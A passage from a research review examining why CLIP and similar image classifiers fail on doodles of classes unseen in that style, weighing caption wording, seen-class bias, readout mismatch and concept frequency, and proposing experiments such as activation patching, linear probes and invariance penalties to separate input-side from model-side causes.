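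Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, similarly study how a model's internal decision process changes between training and test images. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, by contrast, argues that detailed accounts of features and circuits often don't provide signals that predict failure, and looks instead for measurements of the whole network, much as doctors use biomarkers. The high correlations for CAS count against the strongest form of this objection. But a measure can predict failures well without identifying their cause, and explaining the doodle failure requires knowing the cause.

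### Attention heads that work across styles

Different image styles can also share components in a model's later stages. Kim and colleagues studied large vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes features to a language model that answers questions about the image. They looked for the attention heads that carry information from the image to the answer when a model names the main object.

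Because silencing single heads revealed so little, they blocked many heads at once, in different combinations. They recorded each combination as a list $\mathbf{x}$ with a 1 for every working head and a 0 for every blocked one, and fitted a linear model to the score of the correct answer:

$$\hat\pi(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol\theta + b$$

Each number in $\boldsymbol\theta$ estimates the contribution of one head, and $b$ is a constant. The linear model explained more than 77% of the variation in the score, on average, for each of the ten models tested. Silencing combinations of heads handles backup heads better than silencing one head at a time, because some combinations include a head together with those that could replace it.

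The models tended to use similar heads for objects of related kinds, and for the same object at different sizes and positions. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 300 DomainNet images from the Real, Sketch and Clipart domains, and again found consistent patterns across the styles. So at least one large model uses much the same heads to name an object in a photograph and in a drawing.

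They didn't include doodles, and CLIP already generalises fairly well to sketches and clipart. The heads they studied also come after the image encoder. If the encoder has already turned a photographed dog and a sketched dog into similar features, the language model can use the same heads for both, even if the encoder used different circuits to process them. The result is therefore compatible with CLIP having separate circuits for doodles. Kempf and colleagues looked for such circuits in the encoder itself.

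In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to count objects in simple synthetic images, such as black dots or coloured polygons on a white background. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on other counting benchmarks, including ones with real-world objects, by 8.36% on average. The model must have been able to use at least part of what it learned from the synthetic images when it counted real objects. Recognising a doodled lion is a different problem, though, because counting doesn't depend on knowing how people draw a particular animal.

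## Other explanations of the same failure

Kempf and colleagues first tried to explain the failure by the wording of the captions, which might keep doodles apart from other images. They compared middle layers and circuits only after this simpler explanation failed. The failure could also come from a bias towards classes whose doodles the model has seen, from class weights that don't match the embeddings of doodles, or from how rarely some concepts occur in training, and none of these explanations requires separate circuits.

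### The wording of the captions

About half of the DomainNet captions name the style, and the rest are neutral. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the style words gave CLIP a shortcut. Doodles look so different from other images that it may be hard for the model to place a doodled sun near "a picture of a sun", where photographs of the sun also belong. The model can lower the loss more easily by placing doodles in a region of their own, near the captions that contain "doodle", even though they then match the neutral captions poorly. That region would have places for the 330 classes that appeared as doodles in training, but not for classes that didn't, such as lions.

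The embeddings fitted this idea, since doodles formed a separate group. Kempf and colleagues therefore trained a model with neutral captions only. Its embeddings of doodles lay much closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the 15 unseen classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%.

If the separate region had caused the failure, removing it should have raised accuracy on the unseen classes, perhaps towards the 28% that the same kind of model reaches on sketches. Accuracy didn't rise at all. The wording of the test prompts probably doesn't explain this. They include "a quickdraw of a lion", and the DomainNet captions no longer contained the style word "quickdraw". But the prompts for seen classes include that word too, and the model still got nearly half of those doodles right.

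The new captions changed where doodles lie as a group, but didn't ensure that doodled lions lie near photographs of lions. Kempf and colleagues also pointed out that similar final embeddings can come from different computations, so they studied the layers before the embedding, using the model with neutral captions.

Ordinary classifiers, which train on class labels instead of captions, provide further evidence against the caption explanation. Kempf and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the same kinds of mixtures. To combine the two datasets, they relabelled 450 ImageNet classes with the matching DomainNet names and left the other 550 unchanged, which made 895 classes in all. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 15 unseen classes for four of the test domains.

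| Training mixture | Clipart | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 17.6 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| Test domain left out | 30.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| Photographs plus part of the test domain | 13.2 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| All domains, but only part of the test domain | 25.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 | 22.2 |

The classifiers generalise to clipart, paintings and sketches about as well as CLIP does, and they also fail on doodles. So a model can fail in this way even if it is never given a style word.

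### Bias towards classes seen in the same style

In all four domains, the classifier did worse when its training data included part of the test domain than when it included none. Adding 330 of the domain's classes lowered accuracy by between 5.2 points (sketches) and 9.4 points (doodles). CLIP's accuracy changed by at most about three points.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model may learn that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen as a sketch. This rule holds throughout training but is wrong for all 15 test classes. Training doesn't correct it, because every sketch the model sees trains it to give a test class such as "lion" a low score.

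To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches in the training data with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out every class that overlaps with DomainNet's. The model still learned from sketches, but none of those sketches' classes were among the 345 possible answers, so the rule could no longer lead it to a wrong answer. The table compares CLIP's accuracy on sketches and doodles when the training data also include all the other domains.

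| Images of the test domain in training | Sketch | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| 330 classes, all possible answers | 28.1 | 1.7 |
| Only classes that are not possible answers | 36.9 | not tested |
| 330 classes and the 15 test classes (upper bound) | 44.3 | 51.5 |

The replacement raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%, which is 83% of the upper bound. It also raised accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1% when the only other training images were photographs, and from 22.2% to 30.1% for the ordinary classifier.

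The replacement sketches came from another collection and showed other objects, so they might have been more useful for learning about sketches. A second experiment makes this less likely. Kempf and colleagues kept all the replacement sketches in the training data and varied how many of the 330 DomainNet classes also appeared as sketches. With two exceptions, accuracy rose steadily as they removed the sketches of these classes. The replacement sketches stayed the same, so they can't explain the increase.

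The same bias explains part of the failure on doodles. Leaving all doodles out of training removes the bias and raises CLIP's score from 1.7% to 4.8% and the ordinary classifier's from 0.7% to 10.1%. But both still fall more than 40 points short of CLIP's upper bound.

However, this comparison probably underestimates the bias, because leaving out the doodles also removes everything useful the model could have learned from them. Removing all sketches raised accuracy on sketches by only 2 points, while replacing them with sketches of other classes raised it by 8.8. If the effect on doodles were underestimated by the same factor, the bias would lower accuracy by about 14 points instead of 3, and about 36 points of the gap would remain. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, since the model trained with doodles may fail mostly because of the bias, while the one trained without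 them may fail because it never learned to process line drawings of this kind.

Repeating the replacement experiment with doodles would be difficult because DomainNet uses all 345 Quick, Draw! categories, leaving no doodles of other classes to train on. Changing the list of possible answers at test time is easier.

### Measuring the bias by restricting the answers

Researchers know this bias from generalised zero-shot learning, where a classifier trains on images of some classes, has only descriptions (such as lists of attributes) of the others, and must choose among all of them at test time. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, compared this with choosing among the unseen classes alone. On a dataset with 40 seen and 10 unseen kinds of animal, one method got 73.4% of the unseen animals right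 when it could answer only with the 10 unseen classes, but 0.4% when it could answer with all 50. Its accuracy on the seen animals was 81.0% whether it chose among the 40 seen classes or all 50.

The method could tell the unseen animals apart but almost always scored a seen class higher. Chao and colleagues say this is because classifiers for the seen classes never train on images of unseen classes, so they never learn to give those images low scores. Likewise, the doodle model never had to learn that a circle with a jagged ring around it might not be a sun.

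A model's probability for an unseen class $c$ has two parts:

$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{unseen} \mid x)\times p(c \mid x, \text{unseen})$$

The probability that a model assigns to an unseen class $c$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to any unseen class, multiplied by the probability of $c$ if it does. Suppose a model gives a doodled lion a 5% chance of belonging to one of the 15 unseen classes and, if it does, an 80% chance of being a lion. "Lion" then gets 4% and ranks below "sun" at 30%, although the model would have picked "lion" if it had chosen only among the 15 unseen classes.

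Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, used this formula in a case closer to the doodles, where the model already knows every class in another style. They took a classifier trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on art or sketches from half of the classes. To correct the bias afterwards, they added a constant $\gamma$ to the score $f_c(x)$ of every class absent from fine-tuning:

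$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \big(f_c(x) + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ absent}]\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an absent class and 0 for any other. With a very large $\gamma$, the model predicts only absent classes. The table gives accuracy in percent on the new style, averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | Classes used in fine-tuning | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 |
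| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 |
| After fine-tuning, with the best $\gamma$ | 73.6 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 |

Adding one constant, $\gamma$, restored the fine-tuned model's apparently lost ability to recognise the absent classes and doubled the original accuracy. Mai and colleagues chose the best $\gamma$ using the test data. Two methods of choosing it without images of the absent classes gave accuracies of 30.5% and 54.0%, though the second reduced accuracy on the other classes more. When the model could answer only with absent classes, its accuracy rose early in fine-tuning and then stabilised, so the features had improved even for classes missing from the new training data.

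Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In a simple linear network, each training step moves the features of an image from a class absent from training in much the same direction as those of the most similar training images. If a change of style affects similar classes in similar ways, what the model learns from drawings of tigers also helps with drawings of lions.

The same test can be run on doodles without any new training. The model trained on 330 classes of doodles would choose from only the 15 unseen class names, so guessing would give 6.7% accuracy. The upper-bound model must choose from the same list, because choosing from 15 options is easier than choosing from 345. Bias explains nearly all of the failure if the first model comes close to the upper-bound model, and almost none of it if the first model stays near 6.7%. Testing the model trained without doodles in the same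 way would show whether doodles of other classes taught the first model anything useful about these 15. Kempf and colleagues offered all 345 classes in their tests, so their accuracies can't be used to answer either question.

The recovery will probably be smaller than Mai and colleagues found, because there is less to recover. Their model recognised almost a quarter of the new images before fine-tuning, whereas CLIP trained on photographs recognises 0.8% of the doodles.

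The other reason is that their model could lower the scores of absent classes by changing its last layer, leaving its features intact. A model trained on all domains at once can't do this, because it must still score "lion" highly for photographs and paintings of lions. To lower the score only for doodles, it has to change its image features. Mai and colleagues created a similar restriction by freezing the last layer, and the features then improved much less. They measured this with a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. Its accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 36.3% with the last layer frozen.

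### When the class weights miss the embeddings

The failure could also lie in the readout. The image encoder might place all doodled lions close together, but far from the class weight for "lion".

Radford and colleagues reported what looks like such a case in the original CLIP paper. They found almost no images in CLIP's training data similar to those in MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They compared zero-shot classification on MNIST with logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the same models' image features using MNIST's labelled digits. Accuracies are in percent.

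| Image encoder | Zero-shot | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.2 | 99.2 |

CLIP's image features evidently distinguish the MNIST digits almost perfectly, while zero-shot classification with the text encoder's class weights gets many of them wrong. But logistic regression on the raw pixels also beat zero-shot CLIP. MNIST is so easy that a trained classifier's high score is weak evidence that CLIP's features are good. The classifier trained on CLIP's features also took them from just before the final projection, so some of the information might not reach the embedding.

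Some gap between the two kinds of readout is normal. On most of the 27 datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of the trained classifier. The readout can explain the failure on doodles only if the gap there is much larger than usual.

Bad class weights from the text encoder are unlikely to explain the failure. The weight for "lion" has to work for lions in other styles, and weights from the same encoder correctly classify about half of the doodles from seen classes. The ordinary classifier also fails, although it learned its readout from labelled images rather than text.

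A mismatch could still affect both kinds of readout. Doodled lions could form a tight group in a part of the embedding space that no readout trained without them would assign to "lion". Training a linear classifier on the embeddings of doodles from the 15 classes would show whether such groups exist. The MNIST result shows why the same classifier should also be trained on raw pixels for comparison. If the classifier does much better on embeddings than on pixels, and the model still does badly when choosing only among the 15 names, the readout is a likely cause.

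In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how well images match their class names in CLIP models trained on web data. They measured this with an alignment score, the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of its correct label, such as "a photo of a lion". They calculated the score before any fine-tuning, for images from five datasets including DomainNet. They then fine-tuned the model on some domains of each dataset and tested it on another.

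The score strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, which ranged from almost 0% for some images with low scores to nearly 100% for those with high scores. Similarity to the closest image in LAION-400M was a much weaker predictor. A model can therefore fail on an image even after training on a very similar one, if it didn't learn to connect the similar image with the right words.

Some low scores reflect labeling errors in the datasets. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images scoring below 0.15 because so many were mislabeled, which removed 7.64% of DomainNet. They split the remaining images at a score of 0.21, and every method they tested, including recent ones, did poorly on the lower-scoring group.

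This doesn't explain why the scores are low. Zero-shot CLIP chooses the class with the highest cosine, so a low cosine for the correct class almost describes the failure itself. Either the image embedding or the text embedding could be misplaced, and Teterwak and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about how alignment arises. Their finding that fine-tuning on other domains rarely helps with poorly aligned images is more useful for doodles. If a CLIP model places doodles far from their labels, fine-tuning it on paintings and clipart probably won't correct this.

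### How often concepts occur in training

CLIP may also fail on images because the concepts they show are rare in its training data. *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* reported that a concept's frequency in the training data strongly predicts CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on it. CLIP's accuracy on doodles matched the logarithmic prediction from a longer follow-up study by Udandarao and colleagues (2024).

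Frequency can also predict accuracy on new combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP could match images with captions when the objects in them had never occurred together in training. They counted an object as present in a training pair if the caption named it and an image tagger also found it in the picture. For a test image $x$ with $n$ objects, they took the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies $f(o)$:

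$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \Big(\prod_{o \in x} f(o)\Big)^{1/n}$$

If dogs occur in a million training pairs and tubas in 100, the geometric mean of their frequencies for a picture of a dog with a tuba is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The geometric mean gives the rare object much more weight, which makes sense if the model has to recognise both.

This average predicted success on the new combinations for models trained on about 3 million to 400 million pairs. When searching for an image from its caption, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for a caption from an image, they did slightly worse on new ones. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them if it has seen each one often enough.

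Frequency can't explain why a class that is common in photographs fails only as a doodle. The same 15 classes appear in all five tests, so class frequency can't account for the difference. Style frequency can't either, because DomainNet has more than twice as many doodles as sketches. If style counted as a second concept, the geometric mean of the class and style frequencies would be higher for doodled lions than for sketched ones, and accuracy should be higher on doodles too. But accuracy is 1.7% on doodles and 28.1% on sketches.

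How often a class appears in a domain during training doesn't explain the difference either. The DomainNet training images contain no doodled lions when CLIP is tested on doodles, no sketched lions when it is tested on sketches, and no painted lions when it is tested on paintings. Yet its accuracy ranges from 1.7% on doodles to 34.6% on paintings. Adding doodles of the 15 classes raises accuracy, so the number of examples matters, but it doesn't explain why having none hurts accuracy so much more on doodles.

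Combining two objects may also be easier than combining an object with a style. In a picture of a dog with a tuba, each looks much as it does in a separate picture, so a model can recognise them one at a time. Drawing a lion as a doodle changes how the lion looks, so a model that can recognise lions and doodles separately may still not recognise a doodled lion. Wiedemer and colleagues expected that their results might extend to combinations of texture and shape. The doodles suggest that whether they do depends on how much of the object's appearance the style preserves.

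Other work finds that pairings matter too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) links CLIP's accuracy to how often words occur together in its training data. The same effect appears in larger models built on CLIP, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two benchmarks of questions about images. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues used synthetic data to control which pairings a model had seen, and accuracy fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar. These results weaken the assumption that CLIP can freely recombine what it has learned separately.

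Rarity may explain more of the failure in CLIP models trained on web data. Kempf and colleagues trained their models on many thousands of doodles, but doodles may be scarce on the web, and a model that has seen few doodles of any kind could do badly on them for that reason alone. Wiedemer and colleagues' method can't settle this because it counts tangible objects and can't reliably identify styles.

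## Experiments that separate input-side from model-side causes

Of the domains in DomainNet, doodles have both the most unusual images and the most unusual circuits. This could be because doodles share too little with other images, or because the model handles them separately for some other reason. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to change either the images or the model while keeping the other fixed.

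### Why the existing results fit both explanations

Kempf and colleagues measured an average circuit similarity of 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other domains. With all domains in the training mixture, accuracy on unseen classes was 1.7% for doodles and averaged about 26% for the other four test domains. A drop of 0.05 in similarity therefore goes with a drop of about 24 points in accuracy. (The two measurements come from models with different captions, but that doesn't matter here.)

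Too few shared features could produce both numbers, and so could a separate doodle circuit that developed despite enough shared features. The circuits may also look unusual only because the model mislabels the doodles.

Measuring more domains would help only if some of them shared input features without sharing internal circuits, or the reverse. An example of the reverse would be a style that looks nothing like photographs but activates the same circuits.

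### From images to accuracy

The possible causes form a small diagram, in which each arrow means "affects".

```
what the images share ────► sharing inside the model ────► accuracy
          │                             ▲                     ▲
          │                 architecture and training         │
          └───────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The long arrow at the bottom represents effects of the images that don't depend on internal sharing. For example, a drawing may be unfinished, or a doodled lion may look like the sun. A fuller diagram would also have an arrow directly from training to accuracy, because the bias towards seen classes can lower accuracy without changing which circuits two domains share.

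In the simplest version, every effect is proportional to its cause:

$$S = \alpha X + \gamma M, \qquad A = \beta S + \delta X$$

Here $X$ is the amount of useful input features that doodles share with the other images, $M$ is the architecture and training, $S$ is sharing inside the model, and $A$ is accuracy on the unseen classes. Raising $X$ by one unit changes accuracy by $\alpha\beta + \delta$, where $\alpha\beta$ is the effect through internal sharing and $\delta$ is the direct effect.

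In the two-part explanation, the model's circuits mediate the effect of the images on accuracy. This requires both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be above zero, and if sharing is the full explanation, $\delta$ must be zero. A model-side explanation is compatible with the same $\beta$, but in it $X$ is high enough for doodles and architecture or training keeps $S$ low.

The existing measurements can't separate the effect of sharing from the direct effect. $\beta$ is 0 if the direct effect accounts for the entire 24-point drop, and 24/0.05 = 480 points per unit of similarity if sharing does. Every value in between fits equally well, and more precise measurements of the same domains wouldn't change that.

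We have to vary sharing while keeping the images fixed to estimate $\beta$, and vary the images while keeping the architecture and training method fixed to estimate $\alpha$. The second experiment also needs a measure of input overlap that doesn't depend on the model. Even then, proportional effects are a strong assumption, because sharing might make no difference until it passes some threshold, as the phrase "sufficient" sharing seems to imply.

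### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the results we would expect if the whole cause were on one side.

| Experiment | Cause in the images | Cause in the model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Keep the images and change the architecture, objective or penalties | No change helps with unseen doodle classes | Some change raises both sharing and accuracy |
| (b) Turn the training photographs into line drawings, or thicken the doodles' strokes | Little gain, because the new images contain nothing the old ones lacked | A clear gain |
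| (b) Add human drawings in styles between photographs and doodles | A clear gain | Little gain, unless the drawings also change what the model relies on |
| (c) Shift doodle activations towards photograph activations, without adding information about the class | Little gain | A clear gain |
| (c) Disable components that only doodles use | Accuracy on unseen classes stays low | Accuracy on unseen classes may rise |
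| (d) Train a linear classifier at each layer on the other domains and test it on doodles | Near chance at every layer | Well above chance at some layer |
| (e) Measure sharing and accuracy throughout training | Both stay low | Both may rise early, then fall as a separate circuit develops |
| (f) Compare the failing model with its upper-bound model | The upper-bound model uses separate circuits for doodles | The upper-bound model uses the same circuits for doodles and photographs |

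Some of these predictions are much less certain than others. For example, the circuits in an upper-bound model could be separate for reasons unrelated to the images. In each test, letting the model choose among only the 15 unseen classes would reduce its bias towards seen ones.

### Changing the model but not the images

If two models learn from the same images and only one can classify the unseen combinations, the images must contain enough information, so the other model's failure is at least partly model-side. If both fail, we learn less, because a third model might succeed.

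The clearest examples are older and concern viewpoint rather than drawing style. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name both an object and the direction it was seen from. One of their datasets shows five car models from five ranges of viewpoint. They kept some of the 25 combinations out of training and tested the networks on those.

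One experiment compared a combined network, in which both tasks used the same convolutional layers, with a design that gave each task its own network. The combined network was about as good or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks were far more accurate on new ones. Extra neurons don't explain this, since separate networks with one eighth as many neurons still did much better than a widened combined network.

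To look for a reason, they scored how consistently each neuron responds to one category across viewpoints:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}\;\times\;\big(1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min})\big)}$$

The first factor compares the neuron's average activity for its preferred category, $\hat a$, with its average for the others, $\bar a$. The second factor is high when activity for the preferred category barely changes with viewpoint. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 for its preferred car and 0.3 for the others, and its activity for the preferred car ranges from 0.8 to 1.0. The factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the score is 0.63.

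Separate networks had higher scores and higher accuracy. But Madan and colleagues changed the architecture, not the score directly, so the higher scores may not have caused the higher accuracy. The result also may not apply to CLIP. CLIP has to learn both class and style when captions name both, but taking the style words out of the captions, which removes much of the style task, didn't help with doodles.

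A small side experiment gives more direct evidence of a model-side cause. In images of handwritten digits at different positions, removing the network's final pooling operation reduced digit recognition on new combinations of digit and position to the baseline, even though the training images were the same. Pooling combines activations from different positions, which helps the network recognize a digit wherever it appears. There is no equally simple operation for ignoring drawing style.

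Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, tried to raise a nearly identical score directly. They added a term to the loss that penalises differences between a layer's activations for two images $x$ and $x'$ of the same category:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf g(x) - \mathbf g(x') \rVert_2$$

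They also tried training for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, and tuning batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using running averages. They tested each method on four datasets at three levels of variety in the training combinations, for 12 settings in total. The table counts the settings in which the score and the accuracy on new combinations rose.

| Method | Score rose | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose where the score rose | Accuracy rose where it didn't |
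|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned batch normalisation | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Penalty on differences | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |

The penalty gives the best evidence for $\beta$, because it targets internal sharing without changing the images. Whenever it raised the score, accuracy rose too. But accuracy also rose in 6 of the 10 cases where one of the methods didn't raise the score, so something other than the score must be able to improve accuracy. Sakai and colleagues chose the penalty's strength based on accuracy on new combinations in a separate trial, which favours strengths that improve accuracy whether or not they raise the score.

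To apply this method to doodles, we could penalise differences between photographs and doodles of the same class for the 330 seen classes, then test the model on the other 15. Good performance on those 15 would be strong evidence of a model-side cause.

A bad result would depend on which penalty was used. Son and colleagues improved on ordinary fine-tuning when they separated style from class, but not when they made whole domains indistinguishable. If they had tried only the second method, they might have concluded that changing the training doesn't help. The second method, unlike the penalty on same-category pairs, doesn't try to match lions with lions.

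### Changing the images but not the model

If changing the training images improves a model, this points to an input-side cause only if the change added information. An edge map keeps only the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. If a fixed formula turns photographs of lions into edge maps, the maps contain no information about lions that the photographs lacked. So if a model trained on these maps recognises doodled lions, the photographs must also have contained enough information, and the model trained on them failed to use it.

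Such a result would still support part of the two-part explanation, because making the images more alike would have increased accuracy, perhaps through shared circuits. But it would count against the claim that the images originally had too little in common. The method of making the line drawings also matters, because a network that learned to draw from human sketches could add drawing conventions that aren't in the photographs, such as how people simplify a mane.

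Researchers can also test the effect of stroke width by redrawing every doodle from its recorded strokes with wider lines. If accuracy rises sharply, the original doodles already had the right shapes, and the model just handled thin lines badly.

Adding new human drawings to the training data could help for either reason. Careful line drawings of televisions might supply features that the training photographs may lack, such as the box with antennas that people draw. They could also train the model to use outlines that were already in its data. An improvement would therefore be consistent with an input-side cause but wouldn't prove one.

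Research on viewpoint again offers a useful comparison. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021), networks learned to identify 50 objects, such as individual aeroplanes. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the objects from every direction and the rest from only a small range. The total number of images was the same however many objects were shown from every direction.

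The networks recognised partly seen objects well in new orientations that looked like a familiar view rotated within the picture, but were at or below the chance level of 2% for most other new views. Cooper and colleagues predicted this pattern with a formula based on the angle to the nearest familiar view, whether the rotation was within the picture, and whether the outlines matched. With 40 fully seen objects, its predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with accuracy in every condition. This is partly because they fitted the formula's 12 parameters to the accuracies. But when they changed the familiar views, the pattern changed as expected. For example, networks that had seen an aeroplane only from the front could recognise it from the back, where its outline is similar.

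So the content of the training images strongly affects where a network generalises. Neurons also responded more consistently between familiar and new views in the orientations where accuracy was higher. We would expect this if the images affect accuracy through internal sharing, although Cooper and colleagues didn't change the neurons' consistency separately.

Their results also contain evidence of a model-side cause. When they randomly rotated the training images within the picture plane, accuracy became high in orientations where the networks had previously been only partly successful. The rotated copies show no new parts of an aeroplane, but they teach the networks that rotation doesn't change an object's identity, much as edge maps would teach them that lines matter more than texture. The networks had therefore not learned to make full use of the detail already in the original images.

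For views that the networks couldn't recognise at all, the cause is less clear. Cooper and colleagues attribute the failure to the learning process, because networks trained on those views can tell all the objects apart, whatever the viewing direction. This reasoning has the same weakness as inferring a model-side cause from an upper-bound model. The underside of an aeroplane, for example, may have details that no view from above shows. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that hidden parts could be the reason.

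### Moving and disabling activations

Activation patching tests how a model uses its internal features. Researchers run the model on one image, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another image. If the answer changes, those activations affect it.

Replacing all of a layer's activations for a doodled lion with those from a photographed lion can't show whether the doodle contained useful information. The later layers then classify the photograph, so the model answers "lion" either way.

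A better test leaves out information about lions. For the 330 seen classes, take the average activations $\bar{\mathbf p}_\ell$ for photographs and $\bar{\mathbf q}_\ell$ for doodles at layer $\ell$, then add the difference to a doodled lion's activations:

$$\tilde{\mathbf a}_\ell = \mathbf a_\ell + (\bar{\mathbf p}_\ell - \bar{\mathbf q}_\ell)$$

If the model now recognises doodled lions, information about them must have reached layer $\ell$ without the later layers using it, which would be a model-side failure. If it still fails, the information might be missing, or the change from photographs to doodles might differ between classes. In a ResNet, averaging each channel over positions first would be sensible, because lions' heads appear in different places across images.

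Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used related methods in *Same Task, Different Circuits* to study an accuracy gap between text and images, rather than between two kinds of image. They gave three vision-language models matching questions in both forms, such as counting words in a list or objects in a picture. The models were usually more accurate with text.

The circuits for the two forms shared only about 18% of their components. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the circuits to test whether this mattered. Swapping the parts that process the question or those that produce the answer had little effect, even though these parts overlapped by only 12% and 38%, respectively, after a correction for chance. Swapping the parts that process the picture or the list made performance as bad as using random components.

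The same could be true of the photograph and doodle circuits, despite their low similarity. Swapping parts between the two circuits for the same class would test this directly.

Nikankin and colleagues also noticed that image activations became similar to text activations only in later layers, after the model had already used them to process the question. So they copied an image's activations from later layers into earlier ones. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap. The gains varied a lot. Pixtral-12B gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, while Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 on recalling facts about people and landmarks.

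The activations came from the same image, so the model had already extracted the useful information, and part of the gap was therefore model-side. As a control, the same procedure with text prompts gave a smaller gain in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But Nikankin and colleagues report the gain from the combination of layers that worked best for each task, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

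A failed patch can also mislead. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching only the last token, a common method for language models, left 90 to 98% of vision-language models' answers unchanged. The visual information was spread over many image tokens, and patching the whole sequence worked much better. If patching a few neurons doesn't help with doodles, researchers should try larger groups before concluding that the information is missing.

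Researchers can test for a separate doodle circuit by disabling components. If such a circuit pushes doodled lions towards seen classes such as the sun, turning it off might raise accuracy on doodled lions and lower it on the seen classes. Disabling the components that doodles share with photographs should then hardly change accuracy on seen doodle classes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses a related approach for image classifiers, withdrawing a visual cue at one depth at a time. Researchers could withdraw colour and texture from photographs of lions the same way to measure how well the model recognises them from outlines alone.

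### Linear classifiers at each layer

A linear classifier trained on a layer's activations shows whether that layer contains a simple rule for telling classes apart. We would train the classifier on photographs, paintings, sketches and clipart of the 15 classes, then test it on doodles. Training another classifier on doodles of the same classes makes the result easier to interpret.

| Trained on other domains | Trained on doodles | Likely meaning |
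|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The layer represents the classes similarly in both |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The layer distinguishes doodles of the classes, but with different features or a different arrangement |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The layer doesn't distinguish the doodles in a simple way |

The most informative result would be high accuracy in a middle layer followed by a drop in later ones. This would mean that the images share usable features which the later layers lose. Low accuracy in every layer would be harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned to detect outlines that both kinds of image contain. The classifiers should also be compared with ones trained on raw pixels and on an untrained network, which may already pick up simple similarities in shape.

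A classifier can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the features the classifier found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images and warns that the information researchers can read from a layer may differ from the information that affects the model's answer. Patching the layer the classifier reads would help check whether the model uses those features.

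### Following training and adding doodles

If sharing causes generalisation, it should increase before accuracy does. Sakai and colleagues found that their score increased in the same settings where accuracy improved. They write that the increases "precede" the gains, but they don't mean that the score rose earlier in training. In their longer runs, accuracy on new combinations sometimes kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off, so measuring only the finished model can miss much of the change.

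Timing alone would still be weak evidence. Suppose the correct class for a doodled lion gradually rises from 200th to 2nd place among 345. Accuracy on that image stays at zero until the correct class reaches first place, so almost anything that improves gradually will appear to come first. Comparing sharing with the score of the correct class would be better. A more revealing pattern would be an early rise in both sharing and accuracy on unseen classes, followed by a fall in both as the model gets better at the seen doodle classes. This would mean that the early model could use features that the finished model doesn't use.

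Comparing the failing model with its upper-bound model has a different problem, because a model trained on doodled lions doesn't need to reuse the circuits it uses for photographs. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, networks reached almost perfect accuracy on fully seen objects whether or not their neurons responded consistently across views. So if an upper-bound model had separate circuits for doodles, that wouldn't show that doodles and photographs have too little in common.

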